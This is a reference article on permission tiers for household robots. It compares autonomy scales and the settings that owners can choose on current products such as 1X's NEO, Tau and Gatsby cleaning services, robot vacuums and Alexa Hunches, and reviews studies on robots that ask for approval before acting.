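# Permission tiers for household robots that act without being asked

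## What a permission tier is

A permission tier is a level of freedom that an owner grants a household robot, defined by how much of each action a person decides. The tiers range from a person steering every movement of the robot's arm to the robot choosing its own chores and reporting on them afterwards. Permission tiers now matter in practice because companies are starting to sell and rent general-purpose home robots, and they want these robots to notice chores and do them unprompted. Because such a robot can move around the house and handle objects, its owner has to decide what it may start by itself, which was never necessary with a dishwasher.

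The five tiers below are this reference's own arrangement of published autonomy scales, and no known maker uses them. They describe a robot's permission rather than its ability. A robot that could run a kitchen alone may have permission only to fetch what someone names, and an owner can give a clumsy robot more freedom than it can use well.

### Acting unaided and acting unasked

Roboticists often describe a robot's work as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. Software uses data from cameras and other sensors to estimate what is in the room and where. A planner then breaks a goal into steps, such as driving to the table, opening the gripper and closing it round the glass. Motors carry out the steps, the sensors register the result, and the loop begins again. According to *Autonomy*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction, many current designs also run quick reflexes underneath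 the slower planning, so that a sensor reading can act on the motors directly, for instance to stop a wheel before it reaches a foot.

Either a person supplies the goal that enters the planning step or the robot forms it. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two senses of "autonomy" along roughly this line. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine works without outside help; the paper's example is a Roomba, which can vacuum a room unassisted. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and the Mars rover had little of it because NASA's engineers directed it closely.

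A robot can carry out a task with little help and still have almost no freedom to start one without being asked. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes assistive kitchen robots with three settings, which a user commands through an eye tracker and electrodes that pick up brain activity. Even at the top setting, "full automation", the user chooses the food or drink, and the robot then does all the driving and gripping.

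In an example from *ProAct* (2026), a benchmark for machines that take initiative, a robot replaces a trash bag before it overflows, with nobody in the room. The physical work is as ordinary as fetching a drink, but nobody has asked for it. Someone who says "clear that glass" also tells the robot that the glass is no longer in use, that now is a good moment, and that the noise of a machine crossing the room is acceptable. Without the order, the robot has to guess all of this, which is why *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) reserves its highest level of proactivity for a robot that receives no goal and must infer one from what people have done before.

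When a robot fails at a task it was told to do, it usually carried out the task badly, though sometimes the order itself was bad. A task nobody asked for can be a mistake even if the robot does it well, such as when it puts a glass in the sink without breaking it but somebody still wanted the glass.

### The five tiers and one glass of water

| Tier | Name | What a person decides | What the robot decides |
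|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct control | Every movement | Next to nothing |
| 2 | On command | Which task, and when | How to do it |
| 3 | Ask first | Whether to accept a proposal | What to propose, and how to do it |
| 4 | Standing rules | The schedule or trigger, in advance | Whether the trigger has occurred, and how to do the task |
| 5 | Own initiative | The outer limits, and whether to object | The task, the moment and the method |

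Suppose a half-full glass of water is on a low table in the living room at eleven at night, and the owner has gone up to bed.

Under Direct control, the robot moves the glass only when a person is driving it. That person may be the owner or a remote operator, who is someone outside the home, usually the maker's employee, who sees through its cameras. In either case, the person judges the distance to the rim and closes the gripper.

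In the on-command tier, the robot does the work, but only when the owner asks. If the owner tells it to take a glass of water to the kitchen, the robot finds the glass, works out a grip that won't spill the water, and carries it there.

Under Ask first, the robot spots the glass without prompting and sends a message to the owner's phone, offering to clear it. The owner is asleep, so the robot waits until morning.

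Under Standing rules, the robot acts on instructions the owner gave in advance. For example, the owner might have told it last week to clear cups and glasses from the living room after half past ten. After that time, the robot clears away any glass it detects, though nobody has decided about that particular glass. It does so even if the owner meant to come back down at midnight and take a tablet with the water.

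At the own-initiative tier, the robot needs no rule about glasses. It might infer that the cat that crosses the low table every night could knock the glass off, move the glass to a shelf, and leave a note about it for the morning. In a more cautious version of this tier, the robot first announces what it is about to do and allows a veto window, a short period in which a person can cancel the action.

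Asking first and a veto window both send a message to the owner's phone, but they differ in what the robot does if nobody answers. A robot that proposes clearing a glass leaves it on the table unless someone agrees. With a veto window, the robot announces that it will clear the glass and does so unless someone objects, so the window is no use to an owner who is asleep.

The boundary between Standing rules and Own initiative is less clear than the numbering suggests. "Clear glasses after half past ten" leaves the robot little to decide. "Keep the living room tidy" is also a rule the owner set, but the robot must decide whether a half-finished jigsaw counts as untidy. A usable test is whether the owner, knowing the rule and seeing the room, could have predicted the action. If not, the robot is acting at tier 5, even if the settings menu labels it differently.

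A tier also applies to a task, not to a whole robot. *Autonomy* cites Miller and Parasuraman, two automation researchers, who say that such scales are most useful when applied to each subtask separately, and that one number for an entire system is an average. Johnson and colleagues go further, arguing that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. By that reasoning, a driverless car that cannot cope with traffic is still fully autonomous at following an empty road. One household robot might therefore have tier 4 for glasses, tier 2 for anything near the stove and tier 1 for the good vase.

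### The other parts of a grant

The tier determines who starts an action. A complete grant of permission has three more parts, which an owner could in principle set separately.

Scope is the set of rooms, objects, hours and people to which a permission applies. An owner can also limit scope by setting no-go zones, which are areas or objects the robot has been told to avoid. Scope accounts for much of the difference in risk between permissions. Letting a robot handle socks on its own initiative is much safer than letting it handle the contents of the medicine cabinet, though both permissions belong to the same tier.

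Administrative permission is the right to change settings, users, linked devices, purchases or the robot's own permissions. It is separate from the ladder because it covers the rules for chores rather than any particular chore. Whoever holds it can also override the ladder. A robot on Ask first that can edit its own settings can remove that restriction, and so can a visitor who knows the administrator's password.

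The last question is who may watch through the robot or drive it. The candidates are the owner, a partner, a carer, a relative with the app, and a remote operator the owner has never met.

A robot can rank high on one of these parts and low on another, and this is not unusual. A robot vacuum on a timer starts work by itself every morning, but its scope is limited to the floor. A humanoid under Direct control is at the bottom of the ladder and makes no choices about the house, but if its driver is an employee in another city, a stranger can see the bedroom. That owner might have more privacy with a robot on Own initiative that stays in the kitchen, cannot change any settings and sends no pictures out of the house. A full grant for the glass could read: standing rule; cups and glasses only; living room and kitchen; half past ten until six; never while anyone is in the room; no right to change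 any of these terms; no outside viewer unless the owner agrees each time.

Single labels cause the same difficulty in medicine. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends describing a system's autonomy under four headings: the robot's abilities in sensing, planning and movement; the advice and explanations its AI can offer; how long a procedure can run before a person has to step in; and which people set the goals, consent to risky steps, can overrule the machine and answer for the outcome. Two robots with the same label can differ on all four. The same reasoning applies to homes, although a clinic can usually name the person in charge of a procedure, and in a family or shared flat it may be unclear who that is.

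### The scales behind the ladder

Most scales of this kind descend from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers might jointly run remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist, and Sheridan and Verplank saw intermediate levels of autonomy as a way to get some of the benefit. Their ten levels, in the condensed form that later writers usually reprint, only partly match the five tiers.

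| Level | What the computer does | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything | Direct control |
| 2 | Lists all the options | None (advice only) |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | None (advice only) |
| 4 | Suggests one | Ask first, up to the proposal |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Ask first |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Own initiative, with a veto window |
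| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Own initiative, with a report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Outside the ladder |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it so decides | Outside the ladder |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Outside the ladder |

Levels 8 to 10 fall outside these tiers because every tier includes at least a report or short notice. More importantly, On command and Standing rules have no matching level. Johnson and colleagues went back to the original three-page table and found the likely reason. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and it was based on the assumption that a human starts the activity and then monitors it. Because a person starts the activity at every level, "on command" cannot be a separate level. A standing rule does not fit either, since it covers hundreds of future steps that nobody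 will be monitoring.

The same assumption means that even a high level on this scale may involve no initiative in the household sense. Johnson and colleagues show that a machine at a slightly altered level 6 is fully autonomous in terms of self-sufficiency, because it can do all the work, but has no autonomy in terms of self-directedness, because the human requested the work. They also notice that level 6 relies on the human stopping the machine in time, though the model includes no stop function. Levels 6 and 7 therefore correspond only loosely to Own initiative, which they sit beside in the table. The ladder takes its form of notice from these levels and adds the robot's choice of task.

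*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) moved the discussion from automation in general to robots. Its levels run from teleoperation to full autonomy, based on whether the human, the robot or both perform each function in the loop of sensing, planning and acting. The framework works well for the lower tiers because it covers the change between Direct control and On command, where the robot takes over planning and carrying out the movements from the person.

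Beer and colleagues' framework is less helpful at higher levels of autonomy. It defines autonomy by a robot's ability to sense, plan and act towards a goal "either given to or created by the robot". That breadth is sensible for describing how people and robots interact, but an owner setting permissions has to decide whether the robot may create its own goals or only pursue those it is given. The framework's category of "the human" is also too broad for this purpose, because it includes both the owner at home and an employee at a remote console.

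*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) is the closest published parallel to the five tiers, though it concerns software agents rather than robots. It names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The observer can read activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off switch. The approver steps in only when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent, and may list beforehand the conditions under which the agent must ask for consent. The agent goes ahead with anything the approver forgot to list. Standing rules instead list the occasions on which the robot may start, so the robot doesn't do anything the owner forgot to list.

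All of these scales have a single dimension, but Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) argue in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that a robot can gain freedom without the person losing an equal amount of control. They reviewed 500 research papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition of robot autonomy. In 178 of those, it meant the absence of a human operator, which they call operational autonomy. Only three papers dealt with what they call intentional autonomy, the degree to which the robot is working towards a goal it represents internally.

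Kim and colleagues treat robot autonomy and human control as independent axes. A teleoperated robot and a drone swarm both involve their human operators heavily, but the swarm also pursues goals, while the teleoperated robot would sit idle without its driver. A robot that wanders at random has neither an operator nor a goal. More robot autonomy therefore need not mean less human control. An owner could in principle let a robot choose its chores and still monitor and correct it. This classification shows only that the combination is coherent, not whether busy owners will monitor their robots in practice.

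The taxonomy has six forms of autonomy, and two of the others match parts of a household grant. Physical autonomy includes the space in which a robot may move, which is close to scope. Non-deterministic autonomy is the degree to which nobody specified the robot's behaviour before it began to run. It separates Standing rules from Own initiative more than intentional autonomy does, because a robot following a fixed schedule can be strongly goal-directed by Kim and colleagues' definition even though a person set every step in advance.

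None of these scales covers everyone involved. They refer to the human, the operator or the user, nearly always in the singular, which suited an undersea control room. A home can also include a partner who never agreed to the rule about glasses, a child, and a cleaner who comes on Thursdays. The glass on the low table may belong to a guest who is asleep in the spare room, has no account on the robot's app, and will want the water during the night. Kim and colleagues' discussion mentions bystanders once, in parentheses alongside wind, as an environmental factor that might push an aimless robot about. None of the scales gives the maker a separate role, even though its employee may be driving the robot and its software determines what the robot treats as clutter.

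## What owners can permit on today's home robots

As of December 2026, humanoid robots in private homes still depend heavily on remote human operators. NEO, a robot that the Californian company 1X sells by preorder, relies on a company employee for chores it has not learned. Tau Robotics, which sends robots to clean homes in San Francisco, has an employee operate each one for the whole visit. The household devices that already start work unasked are older and simpler, mainly robot vacuums and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Each placement on the ladder below is an interpretation of what customers can set.

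### NEO on its own

1X opened pre-orders for NEO on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to 1X's April update, *NEO Factory* (2026), buyers reserved a full year's production, 10,000 robots, in five days. In the same update, 1X promised to ship the first robots before the end of the year, but the ones then leaving the factory were going to its employees for testing at home. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November. Few if any paying customers have therefore used the settings described here, which 1X has announced or shown to journalists.

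1X has not legally committed to those settings either. Under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), product information is only a "general illustration" and carries no warranty. Buyers first see the terms of sale at purchase.

1X promises early owners "basic autonomy". Its launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists opening the door for guests, fetching things and turning off the lights at night as jobs NEO can do from the first day. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says a task that takes longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot alone. Even that much autonomy was hard to confirm at launch. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that NEO did nothing autonomously in a Wall Street Journal test. 1X has had a year to improve the software since then.

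Most of what owners can permit on today's home robots falls in the on-command tier. 1X's NEO starts folding laundry or tidying a shelf when its owner presses a button or speaks. Even 1X's example of autonomy on NEO's product page starts with a spoken request, "Get the door", so a person still supplies the goal.

NEO's Chores feature goes further, letting the owner give the robot a list of tasks and a time to do them, then come home to find them done. A list for this afternoon is just a delayed command, because the owner has chosen both the task and the moment. But TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* quotes 1X telling customers they can also plan "scheduled or recurring tasks" in the phone app. A recurring chore is a standing rule, because NEO will start it even on days when the owner hasn't thought about it.

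Standing rules is the highest tier that 1X has clearly offered on NEO. Jang and colleagues describe NEO recognising ingredients on a kitchen counter and suggesting dishes. That looks like Ask first, but 1X has blocked cooking on the first robots, so a person who accepts a suggestion has to cook the dish themselves. Jang and colleagues also write that NEO will move around the home "to provide help where needed", which could mean that it comes when someone calls or that it looks for work without being asked. They mention no setting that would permit the second.

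### Admitting an Expert

1X sells NEO with a service called Expert Mode, in which a person operates the robot remotely to do chores it cannot do itself. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the robot, the owner books a session in advance with an Expert, a 1X employee in the United States. The Expert cannot connect until the owner gives permission at the time of the session, by voice command or on the phone. The Expert then sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head and controls the robot with a virtual-reality headset. Rings of light where NEO's ears would be change colour while the Expert is connected.

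SMARTmania and BGR both describe a person steering NEO, while 1X's product page says an Expert can "remotely supervise" its actions at scheduled times, which suggests someone watching the robot work. Steering puts NEO under Direct control on the ladder, whereas supervising would leave it on command. During a session, the owner chooses the chore and the hour, and the employee decides every movement. Owners can also list harder jobs for the operators to do, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

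SMARTmania reports that an owner can take the Expert's place and drive NEO from anywhere in the world, using the phone app and a headset. This is also Direct control, and it saves the owner no time, but no stranger has to operate the robot.

The ear lights are the only control here that serves everyone in the house. A guest without an app account can see that a person is looking through the robot, if the guest is in the room and knows what the colour means. But someone has to hold the right to let the Expert in, and 1X gives it to "the owner". A voice command raises the question of whose voice should count. Jang and colleagues say NEO can tell when someone is addressing it, but that doesn't mean it can tell who is speaking.

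### What NEO's owner can rule out

An owner can mark places where NEO may not go, and SMARTmania gives the bedroom and the bathroom as examples. A no-go zone applies both when an Expert is driving NEO and when NEO is acting alone, so an owner who closes the bathroom to keep Experts out also stops NEO from cleaning it by itself. An owner might reasonably want NEO to clean a room only when nobody is watching remotely, but a no-go zone doesn't allow that.

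1X also promises to blur people in the Expert's view. SMARTmania points out that the rest of the home would still be visible, including letters on the table.

The maker sets some limits regardless of what the owner wants. Road to VR reports that NEO may not cook or pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp. These restrictions limit what the owner can permit at every tier, so an owner who schedules NEO to tidy the kitchen every evening may still have to put away the carving knife.

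The last choice is whether to share data with the manufacturer. 1X trains its software on what happens in customers' homes, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to supply that data. SMARTmania reports that sharing is optional and that 1X promises the robot will work without it. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers visitors to the company's website, their cookies and their payment details, but has no provisions for what a robot's cameras record.

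### Robots that come by appointment

Tau Robotics launched its cleaning service in late July 2026. In early December, it was still open only to selected applicants, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026). Maxam says the company usually sends two robots and charges $30 an hour, but Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* puts the price at $60. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told KTVU that the company had eight humanoids and used most of them for development (*Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*).

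Koch describes each robot as "jointly controlled by a human operator and AI". This doesn't make clear how they divide the work, but the operator's part is large. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that one trained Tau employee controls each robot in real time from the company's premises and watches the camera feed throughout. The service therefore belongs under Direct control.

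The customer mostly controls where the robot can go and what it can handle. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in when booking, and the customer can also put any other room, area or object off limits. Tau passes these instructions to the operator before the visit. As Tau explains the arrangement, a no-go zone therefore depends on an employee remembering to keep the robot away. Tau itself excludes ladders, heavy furniture, outdoor work, biohazards and anything involving medication or cash.

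The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that an adult must be at home for the whole visit and that Tau accepts no keys, lockboxes or door codes. Anyone present can stop the visit at any point, which is unusually generous because it gives a guest the same power as the person who booked. Stopping forfeits the fee unless Tau decides to refund it. Tau has disabled the robot's microphones, so the operator can speak to the household but cannot hear it. This is good for privacy, but it also means the operator won't hear a spoken warning when the robot is about to pick up the wrong object. Customers cannot refuse recording, which is a condition of the service.

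The Gadgeteer suggests looking out for when Tau's operators start to watch more visits than they drive. That would move the service from Direct control to On command, but the customer's booking page could look the same.

Gatsby, another San Francisco service, is perhaps closer to that point. Its robot first cleaned a customer's home on 14 May 2026, according to Barrientos's *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*, and The Gadgeteer relays the company's statement that a clean that month was fully autonomous. A customer picks a time in an app and pays a flat $150, with no human cleaner present. When the robot meets something it cannot manage, an operator elsewhere may take over, as Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* explains. A NEO owner, by contrast, has to arrange and allow the operator's session. Gatsby's service is On command, with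 Direct control as a fallback. The Gadgeteer also mentions X Square Robot, whose machines reportedly work in Chinese homes alongside human cleaners for about $7.

Figure, a Californian robot maker, has tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never seen. The tasks, which the robots had practised elsewhere, were tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials. The trials tested On command, because the robots were given each task and had to work out how to do it among unfamiliar furniture, but did not have to decide whether it needed doing.

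### Vacuums and hunches

Robot vacuums have followed standing rules for years. The simplest is a timetable, which owners can refine by room. Dyson advises buyers of its Spot+Scrub Ai vacuum to split or merge rooms on the app's map to match how they use the space, then set cleaning rules and routines for each room. The company says most people skip this step. If Dyson is right, many vacuums operate under permissions that nobody in the house has looked at.

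A second kind of rule starts the robot when something happens rather than at a set time. In 2020 iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, added an option to start cleaning when people leave home and stop when they return, using a phone's location or a signal from another device such as a smart lock. The owner chooses what happens when people leave, but the software determines whether they have left. If it tracks only the owner's phone, it will start the vacuum when the owner goes to work, even if a guest is asleep in the spare room.

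Dirt sensors usually only change how a robot does a job that a person or a schedule has already started. On many Roombas, a sensor that detects a lot of debris makes the robot go over the same patch again. A vacuum that left its dock because it detected crumbs would be using dirt as a trigger, but if the owner had set that trigger, it would still be a standing rule.

Vacuum apps also contain some of the clearest examples of Ask first. iRobot's app can suggest extra cleaning in pollen season or when pets are shedding, and the owner accepts or ignores the suggestion. It can also suggest a no-go zone around a spot where the robot keeps getting stuck. Adding the zone would change the robot's scope, which is a matter of administrative permission, and requiring the owner's approval prevents the software from changing its own limits.

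Some models have a separate setting for remote access. The owner of a vacuum from Matic, an American maker, has to opt in before the app will work from outside the home, according to Matic's *Privacy Policy*. Matic also needs the owner's consent to log usage data. Owners who refuse have the minor inconvenience of keeping track of when to reorder bags and mop rolls.

Alexa's Hunches feature went further than the vacuums. The version Amazon introduced in 2018 fits the Ask first tier. Alexa learns the usual state of connected lights and other devices, and if someone says good night while the living-room lamp is still on, it may mention the lamp and offer to turn it off. In 2021 Amazon added the option of letting Alexa act on a hunch without asking, for instance by turning off a light when it infers that everyone has gone out or gone to bed.

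With that option on, Alexa barely reaches the own-initiative tier. The owner has agreed to the general kind of action but has set no time or trigger, and cannot predict which evening Alexa will infer that the household is asleep. This is tolerable because the scope is narrow. If the inference is wrong, someone reading in the living room only has to turn the lamp back on.

### Who holds the keys to the other devices

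Lamps and locks can have more than one controller, so smart homes have had to settle who may change what. Matter, a standard that Apple, Amazon, Google and Samsung all support, does it with a list stored on each device. The list names the controllers that the device will obey, such as a phone app or a smart speaker, and gives each a level of privilege. The four main levels build on one another. A door lock shows the difference between them:

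| Privilege | What it allows | On a door lock |
|---|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state | See whether the door is locked |
| Operate | Using its main function | Lock and unlock the door |
| Manage | Changing its lasting settings | Change how soon it relocks itself |
| Administer | Changing the access list as well | Admit another controller, or add a person's entry code |

An entry can also cover only part of a device, so a controller may be allowed to switch one socket on a power strip but not the others. The controller that first sets up a device gets Administer access to it. That controller can then give others lower levels of access, or add a second company's system with its own administrator.

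This comes close to what the last section called administrative permission, and a household robot would fit into it easily. An owner could give the robot Operate on the lamps, View on the lock and nothing on the oven. But Matter's privileges have two gaps for this purpose. First, they belong to controllers, and each controller's own accounts determine who can use it. If the robot has Operate on the front door, anyone who can give the robot orders can in effect open the door. Second, a lock will open on any valid command from a controller with Operate, whether the owner asked for it, a schedule triggered it or the robot decided on it unprompted. Matter can limit what a robot does with each device, but only the robot's own software can make it ask first.

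1X recently showed a robot in this role. Koetsier describes a video from Dar Sleeper, the company's chief designer, in which somebody asks a NEO head without a body to pick a film. The head works through the menus of an Apple TV and starts *The Lord of the Rings*. Colleagues were already using such heads, which were factory rejects, to connect their whole houses. The video was a teaser, not a product announcement, and it does not show how 1X would handle permissions.

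If NEO did become the controller of a home, some of its present limits would restrict it less than they seem to. A no-go zone would keep its body out of the bedroom, but it could still control the bedroom heater over the network. A rule against picking up hot things would not stop it from switching on a connected oven, unless 1X wrote a second rule for that. Even an instruction to "pick a film" lets the robot decide which one, and if the television has a payment card attached, it might pick one that costs money. Under Matter's usual procedure, an owner who set up new devices through the robot would also make it the administrator of those devices, probably without thinking of it that way.

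The table gives the highest tier that each product offers. NEO's row rests on what 1X has announced.

| Product | Highest tier offered | What the owner or customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | Standing rules, through recurring chores | Chores and times, no-go zones, when an Expert connects, data sharing |
| Tau's cleaning service | Direct control, by a remote operator | Entry to bedrooms and bathrooms, other off-limits areas and objects, stopping the visit |
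| Gatsby's cleaning service | On command, with an operator in reserve | The time of the visit |
| Figure's humanoids | On command, in company trials | Not yet an owner's product in these trials |
| Robot vacuums | Standing rules | Timetable, rooms, no-go zones and, on some models, a trigger for leaving home or a choice about remote access |
| Alexa with Hunches | Own initiative, for minor actions such as turning off lights | Whether Alexa asks first or acts |

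## The case for robots that ask first

Makers of household robots could put every task on Ask first, so that a robot that notices a chore needs a person's approval before starting it. Supporters can argue that nobody knows how a new robot will behave in a particular home, that some physical acts can't be undone, and that help nobody agreed to can be paternalistic.

### Reasons to wait for approval

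A robot that performed well for its maker may face different lighting, furniture and habits in a home. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe how such differences affected a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. After trying it in offices, a conference room and a cafeteria, they took it to the home of a man with quadriplegia, who ate ten meals with it over five days. Reflections from his forehead interfered with the face-detection software until a caregiver put a cap on him. In some lighting he did not trust the robot to bring a fork near his eyes, so he steered it himself. Working autonomously, the arm picked up at least 80% of the bites at only five of the ten meals. The team, which included the man as a co-author, admits that it underestimated how often a user would need to take control.

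A robot's choices may be as hard to predict as its movements. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take in images and text and can select a robot's next action. The test has 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that favour different values. In one, a robot clearing a storage area for donation or disposal finds a woman absorbed in a box of mementos. By default, the models tended to favour safety and people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with its default choice, a model picked a matching action only 13% to 25% of the time, while random choice would have scored about 20%. An owner who tells such a robot in advance to put privacy first cannot count on it doing so.

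These were small, openly available models, and extra training raised one model's score in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. Better models may therefore follow such instructions well. But a buyer can't easily tell whether a robot has one of these better models, and an approval step gives some protection either way.

Researchers take similar precautions. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a study that simulated a home robot, a researcher saw each physical action on a laptop screen and allowed or blocked it. A family that has just unpacked a robot knows far less about it than that researcher did. This unfamiliarity is a reason for the robot to ask first, but the reason weakens with time. Once an owner has watched a robot load the same dishwasher correctly for three months, unfamiliarity is no longer much of a reason to require approval for the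 next load.

Irreversible acts are a more lasting worry, because one mistake may be enough to cause permanent harm. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) addresses this with a rule for robots that repair equipment on the Moon. A robot may try a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's conditions is false, but it may take an irreversible action only after verifying every condition. Reaching for a spare part in an empty slot wastes a few seconds, whereas pulling a module out of a live unit can destroy it.

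By itself, this rule would let a home robot do many things unasked. The argument for asking first is that most household acts are acceptable only if nobody minds, and the robot often can't check this without asking. It may also be unable to tell which acts are reversible. *When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019), a study of consent between people and robots, gives the hypothetical example of a hospital cleaner who throws away a patient's empty takeaway boxes along with some of the cards visitors brought. The cleaner makes much the same movement to discard both, but only the cards are a loss.

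The argument about paternalism applies even when the robot makes no mistake. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, against their will, for their own good. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) say that "robot-mediated paternalism" happens when a robot takes part in an action intended to benefit a user who does not know the aim or does not want it. They call it "robot-mediated" because people designed the behaviour and the robot has no intentions of its own. In their example, María lives alone after a stroke, and her son offers her a robot that will monitor her health and alert him. She thinks this is unnecessary and wants to look after herself. Any alert the robot sent without her consent would be paternalistic, even if it was accurate.

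Asking first deals with both parts of that definition, since the robot tells María its aim and then waits, so she can refuse. This works only if the robot asks María. If Matthew set up the robot and the requests go to his phone, someone will have approved every action, but María will have no more say than before.

Ghosh and colleagues write about disabled people, who often receive unwanted help from others who assume they need it. The argument is weaker for an owner who comes home to an unexpectedly tidy table. That owner may be annoyed, but doesn't depend on the robot and can switch it off.

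A robot can also ask in a way that makes it hard to say no. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) explored what should happen when a care-home resident turns down a robot's reminder to attend therapy. Everyone agreed that the resident's decision should stand, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. If a robot keeps asking until a tired person gives in, that person hasn't really agreed, so an ask-first rule needs to limit how often the robot may repeat a proposal.

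### How the approval sequence works

Suppose someone has left a basket of washing at the foot of the stairs. An ask-first robot would go through these steps:

1. It detects a possible need. Its cameras pick up the basket, and its software infers that somebody could trip over it.
2. It states what it would do, where and why: carry the basket to the bedroom, because it is blocking the stairs.
3. It waits, and does not start moving towards the basket.
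4. If a person agrees, it carries out that action and no other. If the cat has meanwhile gone to sleep in the basket, it asks again.
5. If the person refuses or nobody answers, it follows a safe default, which here means leaving the basket alone.

Giving a reason lets a person correct the robot's inference. For example, the owner may have put the basket there for a neighbour to collect. The approval should also expire, since a yes at noon may no longer hold at six, after the neighbour has rung. Sarathy and colleagues point out that people can revoke consent at any time or attach conditions to it.

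A designer has to decide how much each request for approval should cover. Sarathy and colleagues think seeking approval for every motor movement would make a care robot burdensome. People who face too many requests may also start to approve them without reading. One approval can cover a whole chore, with further requests at the points where somebody could get hurt. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) proposes "confirmation gates" of this kind for a cabinet that opens its own drawers and a cart that carries things. When a person is looking for something, the cabinet would suggest likely drawers, open one after the person confirms, and check again before closing it.

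Doing nothing is a good default before a task starts, but it can be a poor one halfway through. If the person walks away from the cabinet, somebody may bump into the open drawer, but closing it without warning could trap a hand. A robot that gets no answer while holding a glass should probably put it down somewhere stable. Designers therefore have to choose a default for each stage. Nanavati and colleagues' feeding arm normally waits for the user between stages, though the user can let it continue automatically through some of them. The arm also stops if it goes half a second without an "all clear" signal from a separate safety program.

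### What people wanted from furniture, grasping and feeding robots

The furniture study is the most direct evidence that people want a robot to ask, but it is small. Lee and colleagues interviewed four adults in their seventies and eighties about daily difficulties, then showed them videos of the cabinet and cart and discussed how they might use the furniture. Participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, so that it would not startle or hurt them. They also wanted to hear what it was about to do and why.

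The participants did not want the furniture to ask every time. All four wanted the cart to come by itself when their hands were full, and two liked the idea of the medicine drawer opening with a spoken reminder when a dose was due. In most other situations, they preferred the furniture to respond to a request. In both exceptions, the person could have predicted the help from the situation or the time of day, so they are closer to Standing rules than to Own initiative. Because the participants watched videos and did not live with the furniture, their answers show what they expected to want.

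In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues tested a robot that fed fruit from a fork to ten people with mobility impairments. At the low-autonomy setting, the user chose how the robot speared each piece, the angle at which it offered the food, and when it approached. Other settings automated one of these three decisions, and the researchers built errors into some trials. Participants found the low setting more work than full autonomy, which they had tried earlier, but showed no statistically significant preference between the low setting and the partly automated ones. Eight more people who watched videos showed no significant preference either. A real preference could easily go undetected in groups this small, so the result is stronger evidence against assuming that people want more autonomy than it is evidence that robots should ask first.

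On average, the participants said they would tolerate errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. Those with more severe impairments rated the autonomy settings significantly higher. One of them disliked the step-by-step questions and wanted to give a single command. This is a problem for the ask-first view, because answering can take the most effort for the people who most need the help. Another participant suggested that the robot work autonomously until it failed and only then ask how to proceed.

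Even so, answering questions is much quicker than driving a robot. A participant who had a robot arm without autonomous features estimated that steering one piece of fruit to his mouth took about 45 minutes. Trials in the study averaged a minute and a half.

People may also lose something when a robot does more of the work. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied the sense of agency, a person's feeling of controlling their actions and what follows from them. Their 24 participants, mostly under 31, used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. Software blended two commands to set the arm's direction:

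output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

At α = 0 the person steered alone, and at α = 1 the robot chose the direction, though the arm still moved only while the person was using the joystick. Higher values of α produced shorter paths to the object but lower ratings for statements about feeling in control. Across the trials, longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52). The researchers measured performance by path length, so the study does not show that autonomy made grasps more successful.

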